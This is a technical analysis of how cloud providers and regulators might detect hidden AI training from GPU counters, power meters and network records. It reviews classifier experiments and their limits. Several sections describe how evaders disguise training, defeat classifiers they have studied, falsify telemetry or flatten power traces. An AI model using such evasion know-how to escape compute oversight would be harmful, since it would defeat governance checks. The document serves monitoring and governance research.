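An engineer could write rules by hand, for example that steady high utilisation means training. The more common approach is to fit a statistical model to examples, which takes five steps:

1. Run jobs whose type is known, and record the readings.
2. Cut each recording into windows, for example of 30 seconds. Nine readings taken once a second give 270 numbers per window.
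3. Condense each window into features, such as the average power draw, how much it varies, and how closely the signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier.
4. Let an algorithm find the combinations of features that best separate the labelled types.
5. Test the result on jobs that played no part in the fitting.

The last step is easy to get wrong because two windows from the same run look almost alike. If one is used to fit the classifier and the other to test it, the classifier can score well just by recognising the run. Researchers therefore have to hold out whole runs. They can also hold out every run of a particular program or on a particular chip. The result for unfamiliar programs matters most to a provider, because customers constantly bring programs it has never labelled.

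The best-known early work, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), published recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from a research cluster at MIT, with seven readings from each GPU, including utilisation, memory, temperature and power. The task was to identify a job's neural network, from 26 variants of ten architectures, using one minute of readings. The best of the team's basic methods reduced each minute to 28 numbers describing how the readings varied together. It was right 93.0 percent of the time on a minute from the middle of a job but only 81.8 percent on the first minute, possibly because loading data produces similar readings whichever network follows. Heim and colleagues cite a later classifier that reached 95 percent on the same data.

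Every labelled job in the test that produced that figure was a training job. The test therefore measured how well telemetry identifies which network is being trained, and could not show whether telemetry separates training from inference, or AI from other work.

Heim and colleagues also gave three reasons why such results might not carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than customers' would be. The researchers also used few hardware configurations. And an error rate of 5 percent may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers build classifiers for the few configurations they offer that can train a frontier model efficiently, pool labelled data with providers of similar hardware, and investigate further when the classifier is unsure.

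### Nine counters, read once a second

The most thorough test so far came in June 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, set out to detect training even when someone is trying to hide it. They used nine counters that NVIDIA's standard management library, NVML, provides on the company's GPUs:

- how busy the GPU is
- how busy its memory is
- how much memory is in use
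- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory (two counters)
- data sent and received over PCIe, the link between the GPU and the rest of the server (two counters)

Reading chip telemetry once a second does not measurably slow the job. The readings contain no code, data or model weights, but that does not settle whether they are private.

The two researchers made 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours in total, on nine GPU models from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised nearly half of the training runs (421) as something else. The undisguised training runs used models ranging from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters split over several GPUs.

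They computed 166 features from each 30-second window. Most were simple statistics, such as the average, spread and extremes of each counter. Others measured repeating patterns, for example with a Fourier transform of the power signal. They then fitted a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree classifies a window by a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, and the trees then vote on the result. A simpler method that only adds up weighted features was about 8 percentage points less accurate, so much of the information is in combinations of features.

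The random forest classified 98.2 percent of windows correctly as training or not. It detected 98.9 percent of training, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent. Shortening the windows to five seconds lowered accuracy only slightly, to 98.15 percent. The classifier outputs a probability, so its user can choose the threshold for flagging a window as training. A regulator looking for secret training would set a low threshold, while a provider that wants to avoid bothering honest customers would set a higher one.

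*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a LessWrong post that builds on this work, gives 98.2 percent as the accuracy when the operator acts in good faith. In fact the figure covers nearly all the runs, including the disguised ones. But it is also not a measure of how the classifier copes with a new disguise. The researchers held out whole runs at random, so the classifier had usually seen other runs of the same program, honest or disguised. They tested unfamiliar cases separately:

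| What was new to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The run, but usually not the program | 98.2% |
| The program (honest jobs only) | 97.6% on average |
| The GPU model | 100% on eight models, at least 99.4% on the B200 |
| The type of disguise, by attackers without access to the classifier | 95.2% on average |
| The type of disguise, including attackers who knew the classifier | 92.2% on average |

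The 97.6 percent result for unfamiliar honest programs is probably the best guide to ordinary use, and it is encouragingly close to the headline figure.

The results for new GPU models are also good, which answers much of the worry about hardware: a provider that buys a new generation of chips may not have to start again. It does need data from a variety of chips, because classifiers fitted on a single consumer GPU often got fewer than half the cases right on data-centre GPUs. Results were better on unfamiliar hardware than in the headline test, presumably because the hardware comparison leaves out the disguised runs. Rahman and Tajdari introduce it in a discussion of honest ones. Many of the programs also ran on more than one chip model, so the classifiers had often been fitted on the same job running on other hardware.

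The worry about who ran the jobs still applies, because the researchers ran all of them. The 1,404 runs took about 65 hours of clock time, or less than three minutes each on average. A frontier training run lasts for weeks, during which engineers save copies of the model, pause to evaluate it and restart after failures. Few of these events would happen in a three-minute run. The experiments also used only NVIDIA chips, with at most eight GPUs in one server.

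Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once, which is how companies normally serve a language model. This gap matters most for false alarms, because a busy service groups many users' requests together and can keep its chips almost as steadily occupied as training does. The 3.06 percent figure could therefore be too low for the customers a provider is most likely to accuse wrongly.

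Better data would help, but it is hard to get. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* argues that leading AI companies run jobs of realistic size but probably won't publish labelled recordings of them, while independent researchers can label their jobs but can't run large ones. The post suggests starting with publicly funded projects. Switzerland's Alps cluster, for example, has more than 10,000 GPUs and was used to train Apertus, a model with public weights and training data. Recordings from such a cluster would show what a large run looks like over weeks, although one research project would represent little of the variety of jobs on a commercial cloud.

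A provider would also have to take readings more often than some providers do now. Crusoe takes one reading a minute, so a 30-second window would contain one reading or none. Even one reading a second cannot show a cycle shorter than two seconds. Small models go through many training steps in that time, so the classifier must be detecting slower patterns in their readings. The steps of a very large model can last several seconds, so their rhythm might be easier to see at this rate, but nobody has tested that with these counters.

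### How disguised jobs fared

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari acted first as the evader, looking for ways to disguise training as other work, and then as the monitor, adding the disguised runs to the examples and refitting the classifier. They ended with 20 families of disguise. The fairest test is to train the classifier on 19 families and measure how well it detects the one left out, because a real evader would presumably use a new disguise.

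The averages in the table come from this test. The classifier's mean detection rate was 95.2 percent over 18 families that the researchers devised without using its internals. It detected 87 and 43 percent on the two families for which the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, and including them lowers the mean to 92.2 percent.

The 95 percent average across families is a poor guide to the chance of detecting a capable evader, who will not pick a disguise at random. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90 percent, including one at 59 percent that was devised without inside knowledge. A provider should plan for the lowest detection rate that an evader could plausibly find, which makes the telemetry look considerably weaker than the average does.

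Detection of every family rose to 100 percent once the classifier had examples of that family's runs. A disguise therefore works poorly after the provider has recognised and labelled it, though someone must first discover the disguised job by other means. Evaders with access to the previous classifier escaped it up to 94 percent of the time, so a provider has good reason to keep its own classifier private and refit it often. Rahman and Tajdari favour openness and have invited others to attack their classifier so that it can be improved. This is sensible for research, but a deployed classifier should differ from the published one.

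The classifier did much better on training that used more than one GPU. It detected at least 99.6 percent of the training in each of the four multi-GPU families, even when it had not seen that family before. These cases matter more than the single-GPU ones because nobody can train a frontier model on one chip.

It is less clear why they were so easy to detect. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic that GPUs exchange during training over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs in a server. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could at most have picked up its side effects, such as dips in utilisation while chips wait for each other. If it did, a provider that also records traffic between chips should do better still. Training across many servers might be easier to detect for the same reason, which the researchers expect but did not test.

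### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari also give a more general reason to think monitors have the advantage. Because of the backward pass, training on a given number of tokens takes three times the computation of running inference on them, and roughly three times the energy. An evader can move that energy around or do less training, but cannot remove it and still update the weights. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect energy to become a more important clue as evaders learn to defeat the other clues.

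The premise is right, but it compares jobs that process the same number of tokens. The provider doesn't know that number. Suppose a customer trains a model with 7 billion parameters at 10,000 tokens per second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference about two:

training: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10,000 = 4.2 × 10^14 operations per second

inference at 30,000 tokens per second: 2 × (7 × 10^9) × 30,000 = 4.2 × 10^14 operations per second

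Both jobs would run at about 42 percent of an H100's peak 16-bit speed. If energy use is proportional to the amount of arithmetic, the power meter would show about the same reading for both, and the factor of three would affect only the number of tokens processed. Measuring total energy over a fixed period doesn't help, because the total is just the average power multiplied by the length of the period.

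Another experiment in the same paper supports this objection. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of work other than training on an H100 and measured the arithmetic intensity of each, which is the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. In 101 of them, or 35 percent, the intensity fell within the range for training. A language model reading a long prompt does work that resembles the forward pass of training, and the intensity was almost identical. Generating an answer looked quite different, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. They conclude that a fixed measure like this is not enough and that the monitor has to track the signals over time.

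Their recommended classifier therefore works in two stages. The first separates AI from other work using all the features, including absolute levels of power and memory. The second separates training from inference by leaving out those levels and using how the signals change over time, such as their rhythm and variability. This prevents it from memorising how much power a certain model draws on a certain chip.

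So the energy argument does not explain the classifier's accuracy. It better supports the claim that disguising a run takes extra work, much like Seferis and Fist's point that cover activity only adds to the real work. A disguised run will take longer on a fixed number of chips, which helps a provider who already limits how many chips a customer has and for how long. The extra energy use could also help a provider who knows roughly how many tokens a service processes, since a large gap between the energy used and the energy those tokens need would require an explanation. A provider that only rents out machines would have to rely on the customer to report the number of tokens.

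### Who controls the readings

All these results assume that the counters are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. One is a cloud tenant who controls the programs on a machine but not its operating system. The other is an operator who owns the hardware and controls all the software. An outside regulator could rely on this operator's readings only if the operator accepted tamper-resistant hardware.

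The paper's model of a cloud tenant fits only the part of the rental market where the provider runs the operating system and the monitoring tool, as in a managed service. On bare metal and pass-through virtual machines, the customer controls the GPU driver, which supplies NVML's readings. This puts the tenant in much the same position as the paper's hardware operator, except that the provider still owns the building. If the tenant can report false readings, it doesn't need to disguise its workload.

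Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a page about Rahman's follow-up project, describes weaknesses in NVIDIA's software and in any operating system running alongside the job that could let an evader insert false readings. The original paper names three remedies: a way of reading the counters that software cannot alter, a signature on each reading from a key held in hardware, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Together, these would require new hardware or firmware. Until they exist, a provider can rely on this method mainly where it runs the machine's software itself, or it can take measurements from outside the machine, such as with power probes.

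### Wave and GPU puzzles

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the GPU's performance counters, which record the arithmetic and memory traffic of each small program the GPU runs. These counts depend on the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers, so they reveal much more about a model than temperature or power draw does. The method looks for a model that could have produced the counts while breaking a claimed limit on size. For instance, a claim that a service uses a model of at least a certain size stands if no smaller model fits the counts. The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests on two consumer GPUs and the H100.

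This method checks inference. It could help a customer who suspects that a service has substituted a cheaper model, or a regulator who wants to enforce a maximum model size. It was not designed to distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari report that it identifies types of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, and rightly add that this is not comparable with their own figure because the tasks differ. They also report a slowdown of 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a monitored job takes 13 to 54 times as long. No provider could slow customers' jobs that much continuously, although brief spot checks might be tolerable. The method would not work in NVIDIA's confidential mode, which switches off the performance counters.

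*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* times the GPU's answers to four kinds of challenge instead of relying on any readings from the machine. Three of the challenges are calculations: a brute-force search that keeps many cores busy, a chain of steps that the GPU can only do in order, and large matrix multiplications that occupy the units AI models use most. In the experiments, the answers generally took longer when larger language models were running on the same chip.

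The fourth challenge tests memory. The monitor fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, requests a calculation that needs all of it. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of such data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had been moved to the server's main memory. A language model with 72 billion parameters forced some of the data out of the GPU's memory, and the monitor could detect this from the delay.

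Rahman and Tajdari describe their work as detecting training, but their experiments ran the challenges alongside inference and never compared inference with training. A late answer shows that the chip is busy or its memory is full, but not what the chip is doing. They also report no error rates and leave the choice of thresholds to later research. The challenges would also place a heavy burden on a paying customer. The three calculations use extra power and slow the customer's own job if they run continuously. The memory test hardly slows anything, but it occupies 60 gigabytes, three quarters of the memory on a standard H100. These challenges seem better suited to confirming that chips declared idle really are idle.

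### Reinforcement learning as a mixed workload

The classifiers described so far treat each job as either training or inference, but reinforcement learning alternates between the two. The model attempts tasks by running inference, and its weights are then updated based on the scores of those attempts, which requires a backward pass, as other training does.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues mentioned reinforcement learning only as one technique for enhancing a trained model with a smaller dataset. It is now a growing part of frontier training, and a classifier that handles it badly would misclassify that part. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning runs, so their accuracy figures do not cover it.

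A rough calculation shows how the work divides. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it about six, so if the developer trains once on every token generated, a quarter of the arithmetic is inference. But generation is inefficient, because the chip has to wait for memory. Assume that it reaches 5 percent of the chip's peak speed and that the weight updates reach 40 percent. The time for each is then proportional to:

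generation: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40

weight updates: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

On these assumptions, generation takes 40 of every 55 hours of chip time, or about 73 percent. The share will vary a lot with the task and the software, and these figures leave out the time spent on scoring. Still, a training job could well look like inference most of the time.

The telemetry depends on how the developer arranges the work. If the same chips alternate between generating and updating, and each phase lasts longer than a window, the classifier will label some windows as inference and others as training. Each label would be correct, but a provider that went by the most common label would call the job inference. The provider would do better to use the share of windows labelled as training. At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari found, that share would be about 3 percent for an inference customer and nearly 30 percent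 for the reinforcement-learning job in this example. A cut-off at 10 percent would separate them easily if errors were spread evenly over customers, but they probably aren't, because an inference job that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next.

Developers can also split the work between two groups of chips, one that only generates attempts and one that only updates the weights. With 1,000 chips and the same assumptions, about 730 would do only inference. A classifier that judged each chip separately would label every chip correctly but still mislead the provider about the job as a whole. If the provider then counted only the other 270 chips towards a training threshold, it would leave out 73 percent of the chip time and a quarter of the arithmetic.

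To avoid this, a provider has to know which chips work together and classify the job as a whole. Network records could help, because the generating chips regularly need a fresh copy of the weights, which is about 800 gigabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters. An ordinary inference service loads a new model only occasionally, so repeated transfers of that size from a group of training chips would strongly suggest that the receiving chips are part of a training job. LLMPrism already groups GPUs by their traffic, but the paper reports no results for mixed jobs like these.

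Even with a perfect view of the chips and the network, someone would have to decide which work counts as training. A company might serve a model to users and regularly update it from their feedback, so that the same generated text answers a customer's question and later becomes training material. Counting all of that inference as training would make an ordinary chatbot service look like an enormous training run, but counting none of it would leave out work that the update depends on. A developer can also generate text now and train a different model on it months later, with another provider. The chips do the same work whether or not the text is later used for training, so no measurement taken during generation can show whether it will be.

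## Telling training from other work by electrical power

If the provider measures a server's current on a cable outside the server, even a tenant who can falsify the server's reports can change the reading only by changing the work the server does. But a power meter gives only one number at a time, while the chip counters, read once per second, give nine.

### The pattern of a training step

In large synchronous training, thousands of GPUs go through each step together, and their power draw follows the step:

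1. In the forward and backward passes, the GPUs calculate almost without pause and draw close to their rated maximum.
2. While they exchange gradients, much of each chip has nothing to do, and the draw dips.
3. Memory speed, not arithmetic, limits the weight update, so the chip draws less than in the two passes and its power fluctuates in a different way.
4. The next batch starts, and the draw jumps back up.

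In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published power readings from a real training job on racks of H100s. They write that a GPU's power draw can fall almost to its idle level while GPUs exchange data. The cycle of high and low power often takes about a second, but in some jobs it takes tens of seconds. In their recording, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

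GPUs in a training run raise and lower their power draw together, so their swings add up. The total power draw of ten thousand synchronized GPUs swings ten thousand times as much as that of one GPU, compared with only about a hundred times as much if they fluctuate independently, because most of the independent swings cancel. Power draw during inference normally isn't synchronized, since serving software constantly adds and drops users' requests and separate servers don't wait for each other.

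Engineers studied these swings as a practical problem years before the detection experiments. An early paper, POLCA (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), covers planning for more servers than a cloud's power supply could feed at full load. In the largest jobs, the swings now reach tens or even hundreds of megawatts.

### One GPU at ten million readings a second

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cables that power a single NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, taking ten million readings a second. They ran 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, for inference and three kinds of training. The recordings also covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory and leaving the GPU idle.

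Their classifier works in two stages, like the one Rahman and Tajdari recommend. It uses 30 features, mostly the share of the signal at different frequencies, and none depends on the absolute level of power. On models it had not seen before, it was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the most common class. Its F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, averaged 0.955 across the three classes, weighted equally.

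A single GPU does not exchange gradients with other GPUs, so the power dip that matters most in a large cluster was missing. The classifier could use only the forward and backward passes and the weight update, which explains why the update stood out so much.

The inference in this experiment only processed whole prompts, in batches as large as those used for training. That is the kind of inference most like training, but the experiment did not test generating answers, which is a large part of what a chatbot service does. Memory speed limits generation as it does the weight update, so generation might share the feature used to identify training. The 97 percent figure is therefore not a reliable guide to how often a provider would mistake serving a model for training one.

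The probe can sample much more slowly than the one Gargiulo and Kulp used. When they kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still 94.6 percent. At two bytes per reading, that cuts the data from about 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day to 6.6 gigabytes, and five-second spot checks would need far less. Slower sampling might also reveal less private detail.

They then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the remaining one. An added rule raised that last figure to at least 98 percent, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would detect a new one.

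The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a job would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long on the same chips and cost substantially more. All these results come from one H200, and the experiment did not test whether a classifier fitted on it would work on another model of chip.

### Following a drifting beat

Putting a probe in every server would be a lot of work, and a regulator might not get access to the servers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead considers a single meter on the electricity supply to a whole facility.

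They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one. The training load follows a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of how AI disturbs the electricity grid. The cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and the power draw drops by about 30 percent during the exchange. One training job accounts for 90 percent of the AI load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the comparison case, inference replaces the main job.

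Training's power cycle is harder to detect when its length varies. Every GPU waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested link can slow the whole job for anything from seconds to hours. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of perfectly steady jobs, but only 23 percent when the rate typically varied by 0.4 cycles per second.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which follows a frequency as it drifts:

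1. Cut a five-minute recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the typical level for that piece.
3. Choose one frequency per piece so that the total strength is as high as possible, after subtracting a penalty for every move to a different frequency.
4. Flag the recording as training if the average score exceeds a threshold.

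It is like following a singer's wavering pitch through a noisy recording. The singer's pitch changes gradually, while the loudest noise jumps from one pitch to another, so a path through noise alone either scores low or incurs many penalties for jumping.

With the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of training jobs in a five-minute window, even with the largest drift tested. A test that knew the exact statistics of the simulated loads detected every job, so a better method could improve detection only slightly.

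The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33 percent with one reading a second and to 32 percent with one-second averages. Averaging over one second erases a one-second cycle, because the average over a full cycle is the same wherever it starts. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

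Ordinary data-centre logging does not meet this specification. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GPUs. The power supplies in each rack average their readings over one second, and the system logs a value every few seconds. But a metering chip inside the power supply outputs a reading every tenth of a second, before the averaging. Meta could perhaps meet the specification by changing how it stores the readings, without buying new meters.

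A bigger concern is that the search covers only cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, while Choukse and colleagues report that the cycle can take tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. A provider could extend the search to slower cycles by using longer pieces, and a slower meter would then be enough. But the largest jobs may be partly outside the range tested in the simulation.

### Adding up the evidence over a day

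A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 percent false alarm rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day for an innocent customer. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining the windows.

They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows in which inference is the main job. Call *p* the share of those that score at least as high, counting the new window itself. The window then gets a weight of 1/(2√*p*):

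| Share scoring at least as high (*p*) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 (nothing unusual) | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 1 in 5,001 (higher than all of them) | 35 |

The test multiplies the weights as the windows come in and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. For an innocent customer, the weights average 1, so the product does not tend to grow. If the windows are independent, the chance that it ever exceeds 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the customer stays. In 2,000 simulated days of innocent use, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15 percent, close to the intended 0.1 percent.

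The strongest concealment found hid training in 73 percent of single windows. The combined test still caught 44 percent of such runs within the first hour and 87 percent within a day. Monitoring for longer would have caught few of the rest, because in nearly all of them the product did not grow on average.

In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, training concealed in this way needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same quality, or 81 percent more after Kimpson and colleagues retuned the settings. Nobody knows whether frontier models would need as much extra compute. If they also needed 93 percent more, a run of 10^26 operations that would otherwise take 38,000 H100s for 90 days would take about 73,000. The customer would avoid detection through power readings, but its larger bill would make it more conspicuous to the provider.

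### In a rented data centre

The simulation suits an inspector who distrusts a site's operator and has only one meter for the whole site. A provider that rents out machines may have many tenants and no single job that comes close to 90 percent of the load. But the provider owns the wiring, so it can meter each tenant separately.

At Meta's site, for example, main switchboards of about 3 megawatts feed smaller boards, which feed panels of up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for about four racks of 36 GPUs each. A customer with 1,000 such GPUs would fill 28 racks. A provider with similar wiring could run the tracker on readings from any of those racks, because they would all show the same cycle.

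Separate metering removes most of the problem of the 90 percent share. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a job with no other load behind the meter, the tracker detected 98 to 100 percent of runs. In another test, classifiers built on several such measurements detected every run even though unrelated work made up half the load. They also detected every run after lowering the main job's share to 20 percent, but they gave the freed power to other training and fine-tuning jobs, so this result doesn't show how well a shared meter could identify one tenant training a model among others who only serve models.

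Metering each tenant's power doesn't separate the jobs one tenant runs. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, 730 of 1,000 chips only generate attempts, so only the other 270 would show the cycle of ordinary training. Neither power experiment included reinforcement learning.

The simulated inference is the least certain part. Kimpson and colleagues built it from published descriptions of serving software, chose the size of its fluctuations themselves, and have not checked it against recordings from a real service. The training side has more support, since the real job that Choukse and colleagues recorded fluctuated in the same frequency range. Providers are well placed to record real inference, because they have meters and many customers who openly run it.

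### Innocent loads with a regular beat

The tracker detects any regular cycle, whether or not training causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including inference requests that arrive at regular intervals and a non-AI program that repeats the same cycle. Their classifiers used eight measurements of each recording instead of the single tracker score, but every classifier still labelled at least 97 percent of the recordings of these loads as training.

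Some real customers probably have loads like this. A company that uses a model to label or evaluate a huge dataset runs the same forward pass repeatedly, as does a group of servers that only processes prompts. There seem to be no published figures on how common such loads are among cloud customers in 2026.

Combining windows makes this kind of error worse. The limit of one false alarm in 1,000 assumes that a high score in one window doesn't make a high score in the next more likely. A customer with a regular inference load could score above all 5,000 comparison windows every time. The running product for that customer would reach 35 after five minutes and about 1,250 after ten, which is enough for an alarm. A provider should first collect readings from its own inference customers, including those with regular loads, and treat an alarm as a reason to look at other records.

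A card's power-management system can also make its power draw oscillate. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on a real A100 at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second. The oscillation should matter less in a cluster, because the cards oscillate independently while a training job's power swings add up across cards. With 10,000 cards, it should be about 100 times weaker relative to the training swings than it is on one card.

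Power is also only a rough guide to how much work a customer did. The companion paper *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing could run alongside declared work without making the total energy look wrong. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so many different amounts of work fit the same reading.

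Using measurements from A100s, they found that hidden work could reach 116 percent of the machine's capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100 percent because they measure capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work could use a faster one. A less pessimistic estimate, for a schedule that matched the expected energy, was at least 41 percent. They reduced the figure to 5.9 percent only by adding strong conditions, such as letting the inspector re-run the declared work. A provider normally can't do that, but the bill already gives it an upper limit on the amount of work, so it would use the power meter mainly to identify the type of work.

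### Batteries and power smoothing

Operators have a reason to flatten the load even when they aren't trying to hide a training job. Power stations and long transmission lines have natural frequencies at which they oscillate, and a large training job whose power draw swings at one of these frequencies could damage equipment.

One remedy is to give the GPUs pointless calculations during the dips. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's version completely removed the training pulses from the power trace of a region-scale cluster and slowed the work by less than 3 percent. Another remedy is for the chip itself to maintain a minimum power draw, which on NVIDIA's GB200 can be up to 90 percent of the rated maximum. When Choukse and colleagues simulated the 90 percent minimum on their real recording, energy use rose by 10.5 percent.

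Storing energy in capacitors or batteries, which charge during the dips and discharge during the calculations, wastes less. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks whose power supplies store 65 joules per GPU, which largely eliminated the variation in the power entering the rack.

A rough calculation suggests that this storage can hide a one-second cycle but not a five-second one. Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 watts for 0.7 seconds and 700 watts for 0.3 seconds. The average is 910 watts, so the capacitors must supply 90 watts for 0.7 seconds, or 63 joules, which is just within their capacity. If the same pattern took five seconds, they would need to supply 315 joules. The slow steps of a very large model might therefore still show at the rack's input, if someone looks for cycles that slow.

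There seems to be no public count for 2026 of data centres that smooth their power draw, but large operators are adopting the technique. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes filler calculations on rented GPUs as one of several methods the company uses. Elsewhere, Oracle lists capacitors, other energy storage and controls on how fast GPUs change their power draw. Microsoft (2025) announced work on common standards as part of an effort it began with Google and Meta.

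Regulators are adding pressure. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, issued its May 2026 alert after observing large computing loads drop or oscillate within seconds, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that NERC plans to write reliability standards by the end of the year, which could take effect in 2027 if the federal energy regulator approves them.

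Smoothing methods still have limits. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls high-performance smoothing with large site batteries an open challenge. Oracle says the built-in smoothing in some newer NVIDIA racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use, although Choukse and colleagues considered the GB200's expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years. Even so, a provider can no longer take a flat load as evidence that a customer isn't training.

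When energy storage smooths the power draw, the provider can recover the signal by moving the meter inside the rack. The current between the capacitors and the chips still swings, and so does the current into and out of the storage. An outside inspector might not be able to put a meter there, but a provider that owns the racks can.

Filler calculations and a minimum draw are harder to get around because they flatten the power at the chip itself. A fast probe on the board might still distinguish filler from a real training step, but neither experiment tested this. The provider may know about the smoothing anyway, because it can set the GB200's minimum draw without going through the customer's software, and Choukse and colleagues write that filler on rented virtual machines usually requires the customer and provider to work together. A customer's request for smoothing also suggests a large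 synchronous job, since such jobs are the main reason to need it. Smoothing doesn't remove the gradient exchange from the network, so a provider that keeps traffic logs of the kind LLMPrism uses could still look for the training cycle there.

Efforts to protect the grid may also lead to better power metering. Choukse and colleagues propose that data centres continuously analyse the frequencies in their power draw to catch dangerous oscillations early. This would collect roughly the data that the tracker needs. But they also urge developers to make training less synchronous, which would weaken the signal.

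### Where to put the meter

| Position | Readings needed | What it can show | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board: supply cable of one GPU | Tens of thousands a second or more | Phases within a training step, including the weight update | Gargiulo and Kulp: 97 percent accuracy on real recordings from one H200 | Requires access inside the server and a probe on each GPU checked |
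| Rack: supply to one customer's racks | At least 2 a second | The cycle of that customer's job | Kimpson and colleagues: 98 to 100 percent detection for a simulated job with no other load | No test on real racks; built-in storage can flatten the input |
| Facility: supply to the whole site | At least 2 a second | The cycle of the dominant job | Kimpson and colleagues: at least 96 percent detection in simulation | Other tenants' loads and any smoothing on the site |

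The rack looks like the best place for a compute provider to measure power. The provider already has meters there, knows which customer uses which rack, and would need far less data than if it measured at the board. It could use board probes to spot-check customers whose rack readings are unclear. The facility meter is more useful to an inspector who doesn't trust the provider.

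## What usage signals cannot show about purpose and harm

If every meter and classifier worked perfectly, a provider would know how much computing a customer used and whether it went into training or inference. It would still not know the content of the work (the model, code, data, prompts and outputs) or its purpose (what the customer wants the results for).

A company that wants to make a vaccine and one that wants to make a toxin can both train a protein model, which learns from the amino-acid sequences of known proteins and can then propose new ones. They can use the same design on the same number of chips for the same number of days, and their power draw and network traffic would look alike. Even their data might be the same, because some vaccines are made from toxins. The tetanus vaccine, for example, is a deactivated version of the toxin that causes the disease.

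Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. About 38 H100s could reach that in 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. A provider can easily count the operations, but it would also need to know what the training data was to tell whether the lower threshold applied. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might one day help check such reports, for instance by offering confidential computing tools that let customers prove facts about their data.

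Even a provider that can see the content of a workload can't always tell its purpose. A security firm and a criminal can download the same open-weight model (one whose weights are public), rent the same server and ask the model to find weaknesses in the same company's network. Their prompts could be identical. The difference is that the company hired the security firm, and neither business has any reason to upload the contract that shows this.

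### Six concerns

How much a provider can learn without reading content depends on what it is worried about:

| Concern | What the provider can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared large training run | Number of chips, hours, traffic between servers, power cycle | Whether all the operations went into one model |
| Use by a sanctioned party | Name, payment details, login addresses; nothing distinctive in the workload | Who really owns or controls the customer |
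| Cyberattacks | Scans, floods of traffic, contact with known malicious servers | Whether the target agreed to a test; attacks prepared here but launched elsewhere |
| Dangerous biological design | A training or inference job, possibly a small one | Which molecules the customer is working on, and why |
| Mass surveillance | Amount and location of storage, use of speech or translation services | Whose data it is, how the customer got it and what it is for |
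| Running a stolen model | Size of uploads, memory in use, possibly the model's family | Whether the customer has a right to the copy |

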